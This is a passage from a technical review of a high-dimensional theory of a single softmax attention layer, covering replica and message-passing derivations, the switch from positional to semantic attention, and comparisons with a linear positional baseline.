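If the guess has θ = 0, the student's readings carry no information about the target's. The target's attention matrix does not change when u₁ and u₂ both change sign, so the responses of the pulls to the target's readings cancel on average. So θ̂ is zero, and θ stays at zero in every later round. A guess with θ = 0 and a positive m can therefore lead only to a solution without semantic overlap.

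Suppose m = 0 and θ is positive. Reversing the signs of all four readings leaves both attention matrices unchanged but reverses the pulls. Since the readings have mean zero, both sets of signs are equally likely, and the average pull is zero. So m̂ = 0, and m stays at zero too. Cui and colleagues found one solution of each kind, and the one with the lower training loss describes the trained student. If both overlaps start at zero, they stay there, so the iteration must start with at least one nonzero overlap to find either solution.

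### Message passing and state evolution

Cui and colleagues derive the equations in two ways. One uses approximate message passing, the iterative method that Barbier, Aubin and their colleagues used on perceptrons and committee machines. In this model, each round has three steps.

1. Compute the student's reading of every training token with the current weights, and subtract V times the previous pull. The subtraction removes the example's own influence on the reading and leaves c.
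2. Carry out the proximal step for every example, which gives z and the pull f.
3. Multiply every token (with its encoding, divided by √d) by its pull and add up the results. Add V̂/4 times the old weights, and divide by λ + V̂/4 to get the new weights.

The subtraction in step 1 makes the method solvable. It removes a complicated dependence on the training sequences that would otherwise build up from round to round. The readings then behave like readings of fresh sequences, so they are Gaussian and a few averages describe them. The equations above, with each round's hatted values computed from the previous round, predict how m, θ, q and V change. This prediction is called state evolution. It tracks message passing, and Cui and colleagues stress that it does not describe gradient descent, which can take a quite different path through the weights.

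Message passing and gradient descent have the same resting points. Once message passing stops changing, step 3 reduces to the condition that λQ̂ equals the sum of all the tokens multiplied by their pulls. By step 1, c is the student's actual reading minus V·f. By the definition of the pull, z = c + V·f, so z is the student's actual reading. The proximal step makes f equal to minus the slope of ℓ at z. The gradients of the penalty and the losses therefore sum to zero, which means that a resting point of message passing is a zero-gradient point of the training loss, where gradient descent would also stop. Such a point can be the global minimum, a local minimum or a saddle, so the equations also describe solutions that are not the best fit.

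### The replica method

The replica method gives the same equations without an algorithm. It assigns each choice of weights Q a probability proportional to exp(−βR(Q)), where R is the training loss and β is an inverse temperature. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the weights with the lowest loss, so the limit of infinite β, or zero temperature, describes the trained student.

All the averages of interest follow from the normalising constant Z, the integral of exp(−βR(Q)) over all Q. One needs the average of ln Z over training sets, which is hard to calculate directly. The method uses the identity

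ln Z = lim (Zᵏ − 1)/k as k → 0.

For a whole number k, Zᵏ is the normalising constant of k copies of the student that share one training set. Averaging over the training sets links the copies, but only through their overlaps with p, Q* and one another. The exponent of the resulting integral grows in proportion to d, so a single set of overlaps dominates when d is large. One finds this set for whole numbers k and then lets k go to zero in the formula as if it were continuous, a step that has no general justification.

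To solve for the overlaps, Cui and colleagues also assume replica symmetry, meaning that every pair of copies has the same overlap q and every copy has the same, slightly larger overlap r with itself. As β grows, r − q shrinks like 1/β, and β(r − q) approaches V. So V, which measures how easily an example moves a reading, also measures how much two nearly optimal students trained on the same data differ.

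In this method, the overlaps are stationary points of a function called the free energy, whose value at zero temperature is the training loss. Cui and colleagues note that physicists would expect this, and they confirm it by direct calculation. This value can be used to rank the solutions, since the equations alone do not determine which one is the global minimum. This version of the derivation is also more general because it covers correlated tokens and separate query and key weights.

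### What the derivation assumes

The reduction to attention matrices holds for all weights, the test error follows from m, θ and q for any student, and simple algebra connects the fixed points of message passing to the loss. But the derivation does not prove that message passing converges. State evolution can converge while the weights keep changing, for example by moving among many vectors with the same overlaps, and the zero-gradient argument would then not apply. Cui and colleagues therefore assume that the weights converge too, which they call point-wise convergence. They believe that a proof is possible but would take considerable work, because the usual tools rely on a convex loss.

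Replica symmetry is an assumption for a similar reason. It holds for convex losses, whose good solutions form a single connected region, but a non-convex loss can have many separate regions of nearly optimal weights. Two copies of the student may then be in the same region or in different ones, and a single overlap q cannot describe both cases. This situation, called replica symmetry breaking, requires more complicated equations.

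These two closely related assumptions share a standard test, the replicon condition, which checks whether a small random disturbance of the weights dies out or grows as it passes back and forth between the weights and the pulls. If it grows, message passing does not converge and the symmetric solution is unstable. One can compute the condition from the solution of the equations, but it tests only small disturbances, so it cannot rule out a better solution far away.

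Cui and colleagues write that the equations may also have other solutions, but that they found none with a lower training loss than the two they describe. Their search was not exhaustive, and iterating the equations finds only solutions that are stable under iteration. Their simulations from informed initialisations confirm that the two minima exist and have the predicted properties. But a run that starts next to a known solution is unlikely to find an unknown one, so the claim that one of the two is always the global minimum has weaker support.

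In an appendix, Cui and colleagues outline how a proof might go. One would first check the replicon condition and use it to show that message passing converges. Each solution would then correspond to a point where the gradient is zero, and the loss there would be an upper bound on the global minimum. A matching lower bound could come from Gordon's min-max inequality, which compares a minimisation problem that involves a large random matrix with a simpler one that involves only random vectors. The comparison gives both bounds for convex problems but only the lower bound for non-convex ones. That would be enough, since message passing would supply the upper bound.

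### What has been proved since

*Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions* (Vilucchio, Dandi and colleagues, 2025) carried out this plan for a simpler class of models. (Krzakala is an author of both papers.) It proved that the replica-symmetric formula gives the exact minimum of the training loss for some non-convex losses, provided that the replicon condition holds and the proximal step varies smoothly enough. The message passing in the proof starts from a mixture of the target's weights and noise, in proportions taken from the formula. Because this starting point requires knowing the target, the procedure is a tool for the proof and not a practical way to train a student.

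The theorem does not cover the attention layer. In the models of Vilucchio and colleagues, the loss on each example depends on a single reading, the correct output is a single number, and the inputs have mean zero. In the attention layer, softmax combines the readings of two tokens, and the positional encodings give the inputs a nonzero mean. Extending the theorem to the attention layer may mostly take more work rather than new ideas, since one can stack the tokens of all sequences into a single Gaussian matrix of the kind that Gordon's inequality handles.

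The smoothness condition looks like a more serious obstacle. Suppose that the student's readings of both tokens are zero, that V = 20, and that the target again puts a weight of 0.70 on each token itself. The objective minimized in the proximal step is 0.020 if the readings stay at zero, but 0.015 if they move to either (0.44, −0.44) or (−0.44, 0.44). The best readings therefore jump from one pair to the other when c₁ and c₂ pass through zero.

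Such jumps occur when V is large, as it is in the standard setting when there are few examples. Without any data, V is 0.25/λ = 250. Because z never moves in the opposite direction to c, V̂ is at most 2α/V, so V is at least 250(1 − 2α), which is 125 at α = 0.25. The replicon condition contains an average squared slope of the proximal step, and a jump makes this average infinite. Replica symmetry is therefore probably only an approximation at small α, though apparently a good one, since the predictions match simulations well. A sufficiently strong ridge penalty would help avoid these jumps, since it makes V small at any α.

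Other work has proved results for attention itself, but for another kind of learner. It builds on the sequence multi-index model, a common framework in which the output depends on each token only through a fixed number of projections. Cui (2024), in *High-dimensional learning of narrow neural networks*, showed that this framework includes perceptrons with a few hidden units, autoencoders (networks that compress and reconstruct their input) and dot-product attention. This review carries out the replica and message-passing derivations once for the whole family, so they don't have to be repeated for each model. For students that minimise a loss, however, these derivations still rely on the same assumptions.

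*Fundamental limits of learning in sequence multi-index models and deep attention networks* (Troiani, Cui and colleagues, 2025) proves a formula for the lowest error any learner can achieve in this family. The learner that achieves this error is Bayes-optimal, like the optimal students in the earlier work on perceptrons and committee machines. The proof joins the tokens of a sequence into one long vector, which turns the problem into an ordinary multi-index model, for which theorems already existed. The proof requires the formula to have a unique best solution.

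The theory also applies to targets with several attention layers. With two layers, one weight vector per layer and two tokens, message passing starts to recover the second layer's weights at α of about 0.14 and the first layer's at about 0.79. Message passing reached the same final values when it started with strong hints about the target, which suggests that it is optimal here. In a simulation with α = 15, stochastic gradient descent also learned the second layer before the first. The order was reversed in a small transformer that classified real questions, so it does not hold in general.

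The theorem of Troiani and colleagues does not settle the 2024 result either, because it concerns an average over all weights compatible with the examples. Replica symmetry is a much safer assumption for such an average than for a single set of weights that minimises a loss. Their learner is also given the form of the target, whereas the student in the 2024 model cannot reproduce a target that is partly positional.

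The gap was still open as of November 2026. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, derived equations of the same type for a layer with several attention heads. They still assumed replica symmetry in their non-convex setting, though simulations from random starts agreed with their predictions. They cautioned that the symmetry may break when regularisation is weak, which is when V can become large. *Replica Symmetry Breaking and Algorithmic Thresholds in Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) covers the broken case for ordinary multi-index models.

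## The switch from positional to semantic attention as data grow

In the standard setting, Cui and colleagues found a positional solution, with m > 0 and θ = 0, and a semantic solution, with θ > 0 and m = 0. For a sizeable range of the positionality ω, the positional solution is the global minimum of the training loss when the amount of data is below a threshold α_c, called the semantic threshold, and the semantic solution is the global minimum above it.

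### What each solution computes

A student aligned with p₁ also picks up the random content of the tokens, so its reading of the first token has mean m and standard deviation √q. For any weights Q, this signal-to-noise ratio is

m/√q = Q·p₁ / (σ‖Q‖) ≤ ‖p₁‖/σ,

and the upper limit is 2 for encodings of length one and σ = 0.5.

The trained weights do not quite reach this limit, because they also contain noise from the particular training set. Setting θ̂ = 0 in the equations gives

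m/√q = 2/√(1 + q̂/(4m̂²)).

More data make the weights less noisy, so the ratio approaches 2. Because the ratio cannot exceed 2, this solution remains only partly positional even with unlimited data.

At ω = 0.3 and with unlimited data, the formula for the test error gives m of about 0.28 for the best student of this kind. Each token then puts on average about 0.55 of its attention on itself, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 across sequences. The student's average is below the target's 0.57 because weights with a larger norm would amplify the noise along with the signal.

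In the semantic solution, the encodings do not affect the readings in the limit of large d. The correlation between the student's and the target's readings is 1/√(1 + 4q̂/θ̂²), which approaches 1 as data are added. At ω = 0.3, the weights then approach about 0.9 times Q*, which gives a θ of about 0.23. They are shorter than Q* because 30% of the target's attention matrix does not vary with content, and shorter weights compensate by making the student's attention vary less.

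### The crossing at ω = 0.3

Cui and colleagues set ω = 0.3 in their main example. They computed the training loss of both solutions at sample complexities between 0 and 2 and plotted the difference, which changes sign at α_c. They marked α_c on the plot's axis but did not print its value.

To see why the curves cross, suppose one more sequence joins the training set. On average, the minimal total loss rises by the minimum of the proximal step's objective, which is the error that remains on the new example plus the penalty for moving the readings. Because α and the loss are both divided by d, this average increase is also the slope of the training loss as a function of α. Each solution has its own slope, which approaches its test error when there is a lot of data, because a single example then hardly moves the readings.

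At ω = 0.3, the test error with unlimited data is about 0.0028 for the positional solution and 0.0003 for the semantic one. At large α, each additional unit of α therefore adds about nine times as much to the positional loss as to the semantic loss, so the positional solution must eventually lose any lead it has at small α.

Why it leads at all is harder to see, but the case of very small Q gives a hint. When Q is zero, attention is uniform and each token puts half its weight on itself. The target puts 0.57 there on average, so the student can reduce its error by raising its own figure. Let T be a token's score with itself minus its score with the other token. When Q is small, softmax adds about T/4 to the token's weight on itself, and the error falls by about 0.25 times the average product of T and the target's excess over one half.

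- Along p₁, T averages 2.25 per unit of squared length (‖Q‖²/d). Of this, 2 comes from the encodings and 0.25 from the noise. The error falls by 0.25 × 0.07 × 2.25, or about 0.039.
- Along Q*, T is the target's own score difference, so it is large on the sequences where the target's excess is large. But its average is only 0.25, and the error falls by only about 0.011.

With few examples, many random directions reduce the training loss by chance. A direction with a larger systematic gain stands out from them sooner, which favours p₁. The semantic solution eventually reaches a much lower error, but it needs larger weights and more examples. This agrees with Cui and colleagues, who call the positional mechanism the simpler one. The explanation is only partial because it ignores what happens once the weights are no longer small.

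The trained student reaches whichever solution has the lower training loss, so its overlaps jump at α_c, with θ rising from zero to a finite value and m dropping to zero. The test error also drops noticeably at α_c. The training loss does not jump, because it is equal for the two solutions at that point.

The test error drops at α_c, but within each solution it changes smoothly with α. The semantic solution must therefore already do better on new sequences slightly below α_c, even though the positional solution still fits the training set better there.

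### In what sense the transition is first-order

Cui and colleagues do not specify the kind of phase transition. It is first-order by the definition given earlier for the toy loss, because the lower of two separate minima becomes the higher one and the order parameters jump.

The transition also meets the older thermodynamic definition of a first-order transition, which requires a jump in the first derivative of the free energy (here, the training loss). The loss of the best fit follows the lower of two curves that cross at α_c with different slopes, so its slope jumps there. The amount that one more training example adds to the loss falls abruptly when the best fit becomes semantic.

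This makes the transition more like the one in a committee machine with many hidden units than the one in a machine with two, where the units specialise gradually. The positional minimum still exists above α_c and the semantic minimum already exists below it, so their losses could be compared on both sides, and knowing which minimum is global is not enough to predict where training from a random start will end.

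### Simulations that start beside each solution

To check the theory, Cui and colleagues trained the student on random sequences with d = 1,000, so α = 2 means 2,000 training sequences. They used gradient descent on the full training set for 5,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.15, and averaged each point over 24 instances of the problem.

The runs used informed initialisations, one set starting at the positional encoding p₁ and the other at the hidden weights Q*. Starting at Q* requires knowing the target, so those runs serve to reach and measure the semantic minimum, not to imitate ordinary training.

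The three comparisons with theory do not carry equal weight:

| Quantity | Starting point of the runs | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in training loss | Both p₁ and Q* at every α | The location of α_c, and the losses of both minima on either side |
| Overlaps θ and m | p₁ below α_c, Q* above it | The values in the solution that the theory says is lower |
| Test error | p₁ below α_c, Q* above it | The same |

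The first comparison is the strongest evidence for the threshold, because the change of sign could have appeared elsewhere in the simulations. The jumps in the measured overlaps and test error are weaker evidence, because the starting point of the runs changed at the predicted α_c. The runs would have shown a jump there even if the true crossing had been slightly above or below it. The measured overlaps and test error do support the predicted height of each curve.

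Cui and colleagues describe the agreement as good overall. In a chapter on the same model in the doctoral thesis *Topics in statistical physics of high-dimensional machine learning* (2024), Cui adds that the equations capture the loss difference well at all the sample complexities tested. This is reassuring because the equations assume replica symmetry, which is unproved and most doubtful when there are few examples.

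The theory describes infinite d, so Cui and colleagues also trained students at ten finite values of d, from 10 to 500, with 30 runs at each. They fixed α at 1.5, so the number of training sequences grew in proportion to d, from 15 to 750. As d increased, the pairs (m, θ) clustered around two separate points, one for each minimum.

The wide scatter at small d is expected. Random weights have a positional overlap of about 1/√d by chance. At d = 10 this is 0.32, slightly more than the positional solution's overlap of 0.28 with unlimited data. At d = 500 the chance overlap is only 0.045, so the two kinds of student are easy to tell apart.

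In a similar experiment with 70 runs per point, the test errors of both minima approached their predicted values as d grew. (The caption gives α = 1.5 and the text gives α = 2.) These tests confirm that the order parameters converge in large systems. They do not measure how quickly the switch sharpens as d grows, which would require measuring, at each d, the share of training sets near α_c for which the semantic minimum is already lower than the positional one.

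### The phase diagram

Repeating the comparison for other values of ω gives a phase diagram, with α on one axis and ω on the other. Cui and colleagues coloured each point by the difference in final training loss between runs from the two starting points, for α up to 2 and ω up to about 0.5, and drew the theoretical curve α_c(ω) on top. The positional minimum is lower when there are few examples and the target is strongly positional, while the semantic one is lower when there are many examples and the target depends mostly on content.

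The threshold generally rises with ω. Cui and colleagues explain that the semantic part of the target is less visible when ω is large, so the student needs more data to identify it. The table extends the calculations for ω = 0.3 to other values of ω, assuming encodings of length one. A gain is the initial fall in test error per unit of squared length, and the last two columns give the test errors with unlimited data.

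| ω | Gain along p₁ | Gain along Q* | Error of positional solution | Error of semantic solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032 | 0.013 | 0.0046 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.039 | 0.011 | 0.0028 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 0.044 | 0.010 | 0.0021 | 0.0009 |
| 0.7 | 0.049 | 0.008 | 0.0017 | 0.0018 |

As ω rises, the positional direction becomes easier to find and the semantic direction harder. The semantic solution's eventual advantage also shrinks, so it needs more examples to catch up with the positional one.

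The semantic solution's advantage disappears at ω of about two thirds. Above that value, the positional solution is better even with unlimited data, and the argument from the slopes no longer implies a crossing. This explains why Cui and colleagues claim a threshold for a sizeable range of ω but not for every target. The limit depends on the length of the encodings. Very long encodings would make the positional student's readings almost free of noise, and the limit would fall to about one half. The calculation compares only the two known kinds of solution, and a third kind might do better than both when the target is evenly mixed.

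At ω = 0 the target is purely semantic, but the positional direction still has the larger initial gain. This is because, as noted earlier, even this target puts more than half of each token's weight on the token itself, on average. A student can learn that average from positions before it has enough data to learn the rule behind it.

### Ridge penalty and token variance

In an appendix, Cui and colleagues tried ridge penalties λ of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and token standard deviations σ of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, changing one setting at a time and keeping the others at their standard values. They plot the test error but do not discuss which way the threshold moves. The gains suggest a direction for both λ and σ.

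Weights of a given squared length cost λ/2 per unit in the regularised loss. Moving away from zero in some direction therefore lowers the expected loss only if α times the gain exceeds λ/2. At ω = 0.3 this gives the following minimum amounts of data:

| Ridge penalty λ | Smallest useful α along p₁ | Smallest useful α along Q* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.045 |
| 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.5 |

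With the standard penalty of 0.001, both numbers are so small that the penalty can hardly be what delays the semantic solution, so the main obstacle must be the noise of a finite training set. With λ = 0.1, however, the benefit of a semantic fit would exceed its penalty only from α of about 4.5, far beyond the range of the experiments, while a positional fit would reach that point at about 1.3. A strong penalty should therefore push the threshold to larger α. These figures don't account for the student's ability to fit noise in the training set, which can pull the weights away from zero earlier, so they indicate the direction of the effect but don't predict α_c.

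More variable tokens should lower the semantic threshold, because they affect both mechanisms. A larger σ lowers the positional signal-to-noise ratio, which is at most 3.3 at σ = 0.3, 2 at σ = 0.5 and 1.4 at σ = 0.7. It also makes the target's readings larger, so its attention weights vary more between sequences and the semantic rule is easier to detect. At ω = 0.3, the gain along p₁ is about 12 times the gain along Q* for σ = 0.3, 3.6 times for σ = 0.5 and 2 times for σ = 0.7.

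The effect of the penalty also depends on the variance. The loss contains a factor σ², and the target's attention weights vary less when σ is small, so all the errors shrink quickly as σ falls, and a fixed λ becomes larger relative to them. At σ = 0.3, even with the standard penalty of 0.001, a semantic fit becomes worthwhile only at α of about 0.7, compared with 0.045 at σ = 0.5.

### A positional matrix that the student cannot imitate

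The last variation replaces the positional matrix A. The standard matrix puts most of each token's weight on the token itself, while the new one, with rows (0.3, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.2), puts most of it on the other token. Cui and colleagues describe the new matrix as having a stronger off-diagonal and a higher rank, although both matrices have rank two. They also drew p₁ at random instead of making all its entries equal, which should not matter because the token distribution is the same in every direction.

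They report the same overall picture as in the first example, with only the location of the transitions changed. However, the student cannot imitate this matrix by position at all. If it ignores the tokens' content and reads the two positions as a₁ and a₂, the score of token i for token j is aᵢaⱼ.

- To favour the other token in both rows, the student needs a₁a₂ > a₁² and a₁a₂ > a₂².
- Adding the two gives 2a₁a₂ > a₁² + a₂², or (a₁ − a₂)² < 0, which is impossible.

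Opposite encodings restrict the student further. Each token's attention weight on itself never falls below one half, whereas in the new matrix these weights are 0.3 and 0.2. The closest the student can come using position alone is uniform attention, which it gets by ignoring the encodings.

For a mixed target, the semantic part partly offsets this, because it puts about 0.56 of the weight on the token itself on average, while the new A puts 0.25. The mixture's average weight on the token itself exceeds one half only when ω is below about 0.19. Above that value, a student without semantic overlap gains nothing on average by aligning with p₁, because doing so moves its attention weights in the wrong direction.

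The second phase diagram covers ω up to about 0.5, so over more than half of that range its low-data region probably contains no positional mechanism in the sense of the first example. Runs that start at p₁ may still end with a lower training loss than runs that start at Q*, but the resulting students probably attend almost uniformly or fit the noise in their training sets. The experiment supports the claim that a semantic fit has the lower training loss once there are enough examples, but it is weak evidence that the student learns positions first for any choice of A.

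The restriction comes from using the same weights for queries and keys. With separate weights, the student could map the positions to 1 and −1 in the queries and to −1 and 1 in the keys, so that each token would attend more to the other than to itself.

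## When attention beats a linear layer that knows only positions

The test error of the trained attention layer drops at the semantic threshold α_c, but a simpler layer might predict just as well. To check whether the task needs attention, Cui and colleagues fitted the same data with a linear layer that mixes the tokens in the same way for every input. This linear layer predicts better than attention when there are few examples. Attention overtakes it only with more data, after the attention layer's best fit has become semantic.

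### The linear positional baseline

The linear positional baseline is

f(x) = W x,

where W is an L by L matrix of freely trained numbers. Row i of W does the job of token i's attention weights, but W is the same for every sequence, so the layer can attend only by position. Unlike an attention matrix, W may have negative entries, and its rows need not sum to one. Training minimises the sum of squared errors over the n training sequences, with no ridge penalty. This problem is convex, so the starting point does not matter.

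Let B be the target's attention matrix for a given sequence, so that y = B x. We can then derive the trained W in three steps.

1. The squared error on one sequence is ‖(B − W)x‖². As with the student's loss, this error divided by d is 0.25 times the sum of the squared differences between the entries of B and W.
2. Over the whole training set, the total is smallest when each entry of W equals the average of the corresponding entry of B.
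3. Since n grows in proportion to d, this average approaches the expected value of B over all possible sequences.

This is Result 5.1 of Cui and colleagues. For the mixed target it gives

Ŵ = (1 − ω) · (average of the semantic attention matrix) + ωA.

In the standard setting with ω = 0.3, the rows of Ŵ are about (0.57, 0.43) and (0.43, 0.57).

The sample complexity α does not appear in this formula because W has only L² entries, or four for two tokens, while the number of training sequences n grows without bound. In this limit, more data would not improve the baseline, even at a very small α. In a finite system, its expected test error exceeds the limiting value by a fraction of about 1/n, which is about 1% for the 100 training sequences at d = 1,000 and α = 0.1. (The appendix justifies the result with the condition n ≪ L², but the inequality should be reversed, since n must be much larger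 than L².) The factored attention that Rende and colleagues solved is closely related to this baseline, but their sequences get longer as the number of samples grows, so its error does depend on the amount of data.

### The size of the baseline's error

Because W equals the average of B, its test error is the variance of B. With two tokens this is

baseline error = 0.25 · [Var(b₁) + Var(b₂)],

where b₁ and b₂ are the weights that the target's two tokens put on themselves. The positional part ωA is the same for every sequence and has no variance. Only the semantic part contributes, and the factor 1 − ω scales it, so

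baseline error = 0.5 · (1 − ω)² · Var(s(t)), with t = u₁² − u₁u₂.

Here u₁ and u₂ are again the target's readings, t is the difference between the first token's two scores, and s(t) is the weight this token puts on itself. The error does not depend on A, and it falls to zero at ω = 1, where Ŵ = A.

For ω = 0.3, the error is roughly 0.0029. The readings are independent Gaussians with variance ρ = 0.25. The terms u₁² and u₁u₂ are uncorrelated, with variances 2ρ² and ρ², so t has variance 3ρ² = 0.1875. For small t, s(t) is about 1/2 + t/4, which has variance 0.1875/16, or 0.0117. Multiplying this variance by 0.5 and by 0.7² gives the error.

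This estimate is somewhat too high, because t is often large enough for softmax to flatten out. At t = 2, the straight-line approximation gives a weight of 1, while softmax gives 0.88. Computing the average numerically gives a variance of about 0.0081 for s(t) and an error of about 0.0020 for the baseline.

Cui and colleagues plot the test errors for this case on an axis labelled from 0.002 to 0.004, and both values fit that scale. Only the lower value is consistent with their finding that the baseline beats positional attention, whose error is still about 0.0028 with unlimited data.

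### Why attention loses at first

Below α_c the best fit is the positional solution, which has θ = 0. On a new sequence, the student's readings are then independent of the target's, and the test error splits exactly into two parts:

test error = baseline error + 0.25 · E[(a₁ − b̄₁)² + (a₂ − b̄₂)²].

Here a₁ and a₂ are the student's attention weights from each token to itself, and b̄₁ and b̄₂ are the target's average values for those weights. The second part is never negative, so a student with θ = 0 cannot beat the baseline, however much data it has. At best it can match the baseline, by using the target's average weights on every sequence.

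The positional student cannot do this because of the token noise in its readings. For the best such student at ω = 0.3, the second part is about 0.0008. Around 0.0005 of this comes from the noise, and the rest comes from the student's average weight being 0.55, below the target's 0.57. The matrix W avoids both errors because its entries do not depend on the tokens.

Above α_c, the semantic solution captures some of the variation between sequences, which W cannot do. It may still lose at first, for two reasons:

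- Its weights are noisy, so its readings follow the target's only imperfectly. At ω = 0.3, the correlation between the two has to reach roughly 0.8 before the semantic student can beat the baseline, even if its weights have the best possible length. At lower correlations, the variation in its attention adds more error than it removes.
- Its positional overlap m is zero, so it cannot fit the positional part of the target separately. With unlimited data its tokens still put only about 0.55 on themselves on average. This shortfall accounts for most of the 0.0003 of error that remains.

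### The baseline threshold α_l

The baseline threshold α_l is the sample complexity above which attention has lower test error than the linear baseline. Cui and colleagues mark α_c and α_l on the plot for ω = 0.3 but do not print the value of α_l. Between α_c and α_l, the semantic solution fits the training set better than any other setting of the attention layer's weights, but the linear baseline has lower test error.

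They also computed α_l for other values of ω and plotted it as a curve in another phase diagram, which covers the same range of α and ω as the diagram for α_c. The colours show the measured difference in test error between the baseline and an attention layer trained from Q*. Attention does better on the side of the curve with more data.

The errors with unlimited data determine how far this curve can extend. The table shows these errors for the baseline alongside the values given earlier for the two attention solutions.

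| ω | Linear baseline | Positional attention | Semantic attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0040 | 0.0046 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.0020 | 0.0028 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 0.0010 | 0.0021 | 0.0009 |
| 0.7 | 0.0004 | 0.0017 | 0.0018 |

Semantic attention stops beating the baseline when ω reaches about one half. α_l must therefore grow without limit as ω approaches this value, and for more positional targets, neither attention solution beats the baseline with any amount of data. Semantic attention still beats positional attention up to ω of about two thirds, so between one half and two thirds, more data should still make the best fit semantic, even though the baseline would predict better.

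The attention layer wins over a narrower range of ω with the alternative positional matrix, whose rows are (0.3, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.2). The baseline's error is unchanged because it does not depend on A. But the attention layer's average weights are wrong, because it cannot use position to make each token put more weight on the other token than on itself. By the same calculation, its advantage with unlimited data ends at ω of roughly 0.3.

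Cui and colleagues found that α_l was at least as large as α_c in every setting they tried, but they did not prove that this always holds. They tentatively suggest that attention must learn the semantic mechanism before it can beat the best positional approximation.

The split of the test error supports this conclusion. If the best fit below α_c has θ = 0, as the paper's theory predicts, it cannot beat the baseline, so α_l cannot be smaller than α_c. This argument applies only to the global minimum and does not rule out that the semantic minimum beats the baseline at some α below α_c. The runs in the phase diagram all started at Q*, so they measured the semantic minimum even where the positional minimum has the lower training loss.

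### How much the comparison shows

The setup of the comparison favours attention in some respects. The attention runs started at Q*, while the baseline reaches its minimum from any start. The result therefore shows that a better attention solution exists, but not that ordinary training finds it. The semantic part of the target is also an attention layer of the same form as the student. If the target mixed tokens by content in some other way, the student could not recover the rule exactly, and its advantage over the baseline might be smaller.

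In other respects the comparison favors the baseline. It fits four numbers while the student fits d, so it reaches its final error before the student has learned much. The baseline is also given the positions, while the student has to extract them from encodings of fixed length. Longer encodings would reduce the noise in the positional solution and bring it closer to the baseline in the standard setting.

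The baseline is the best layer with a fixed mixing matrix, but stronger models exist. A layer that added a free matrix to a scaled attention matrix could combine the two mechanisms and represent the target exactly at every ω.

A learner that knew ω and A could get even more from the noiseless outputs. Since each example reveals B, the learner could subtract ωA, undo the softmax, and obtain u₁(u₁ − u₂) and u₂(u₂ − u₁). These sum to (u₁ − u₂)², so together they determine both readings up to a common sign. Apart from that sign, each sequence gives two linear equations for the d hidden weights, so there are at least as many equations as unknowns once α reaches 0.5. This count suggests that the examples contain much more information than a comparison with W can show, though it does not provide an algorithm for finding the weights.

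### Softmax attention against linear attention

Later work compared attention with other competitors, on tasks where the informative token moves from sequence to sequence and a fixed matrix is of little use. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) studies single-location regression, in which the correct output is a linear function of one token at a random, unmarked position. A hidden direction helps to identify this token. In one version of the task, the token is shifted along that direction, and in another it is the token that points furthest along it. The student has one weight vector for choosing tokens and another for computing the output from them. Its competitor, linear attention, replaces softmax with one plus the score and does not normalise the weights.

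With unlimited data, softmax attention reaches the lowest error that any method can achieve, even one that knows the hidden directions, but linear attention does not. Errors here are scaled so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1. With two tokens and a shift of squared strength ν, the lowest error of linear attention is 2/(4 + ν), while the error of softmax attention falls exponentially in ν. If the relevant token is always the one furthest along the hidden direction, softmax attention makes no error, but linear attention has an error of about 0.34 with two tokens and 0.66 with ten, and its error approaches 1 as the sequence grows. These errors for linear attention are the lowest possible when its two weight vectors do not mix the two hidden directions. Linear attention does even worse when sequence length varies, because its weights do not adjust to the number of tokens.

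Duranthon and colleagues also calculated the test error in the proportional limit, again using the replica method and the unproved assumption of replica symmetry. Softmax attention beat linear attention in every setting they tested. Softmax was no longer optimal, but its gap from the optimum closed as α grew. Simulations that started from random weights matched the predictions closely, at least with regularisation tuned for the lowest test error, so this comparison does not depend on an informed initialisation. Linear attention is also a stricter test of softmax than W is, because linear attention can respond to content too.

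### Detecting a weak signal in a few tokens

Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, study the task of detecting whether a sequence contains a weak signal. Every token is random noise, and in positive examples a fixed signal vector is added to a few randomly chosen tokens. They compare attention with two linear classifiers, one that averages all the tokens before classifying them and one that joins them into one long vector.

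In the limit of long sequences, with a fixed number of signal tokens, both linear classifiers need a signal strength that grows like √L. For attention, a strength slightly above √(2 log L) is enough, because the signal then exceeds the largest noise value among L tokens. At L = 1,000, √(2 log L) is about 3.7, while √L is about 32. Replacing softmax with a bounded function of each score separately raises the required strength back to order √L.

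These figures assume the best possible weights. Barnfield and colleagues proved an exact formula for the test error after training on finite data, without using the replica method. Their procedure starts with all weights at zero. One gradient step partly aligns the output weights with the signal, and a second aligns the attention weights. They then train the output weights fully on a separate set of examples. The attention weights align better as the amount of data grows, and this improvement is smooth, with no jump like the one at α_c. In simulations with d = 1,000 and ten tokens, one of which carried the signal, the trained attention layer had a lower test error than both linear classifiers.

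Attention can still perform worse in this model. If the first set of examples is too small or the learning rates are badly chosen, the attention weights align poorly with the signal or even point away from it. The layer then emphasises the wrong tokens, and its error can stay above the linear classifiers' error even with unlimited data to train the output weights.

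## What happens when the data or the layer is made less simple

The thresholds α_c and α_l assume two independent Gaussian tokens and an attention layer with a single weight vector. In their appendices, Cui and colleagues relax several of these simplifications, some by extending the equations and others only by simulation. Later theories replace the single vector with weights whose rank grows with d, and the layer then needs on the order of d² examples instead of d.

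### Correlated tokens

Result C.2 of Cui and colleagues allows for dependence between the words in a sentence. Each token first receives a class label, and its vector then comes from that class's Gaussian distribution. The labels of different tokens can follow any joint distribution. Cui and colleagues suggest thinking of the classes as verbs, pronouns and adjectives. Two consecutive words seldom belong to the same class, and the randomness within a class represents the choice of a particular word.

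Once the labels are fixed, the tokens are independent Gaussians, so the earlier derivation works for every combination of labels, and the final equations average over the combinations. The system of equations is larger, though. With ten tokens and three classes, it has 30 sets of order parameters and an average over 59,049 combinations. The mean vector of a class enters the student's readings only through its sum with the positional encoding, so the student can read a class the same way it reads a position. It could then attend by word class, which the standard setting does not allow. Cui and colleagues give the equations but do not solve an example.

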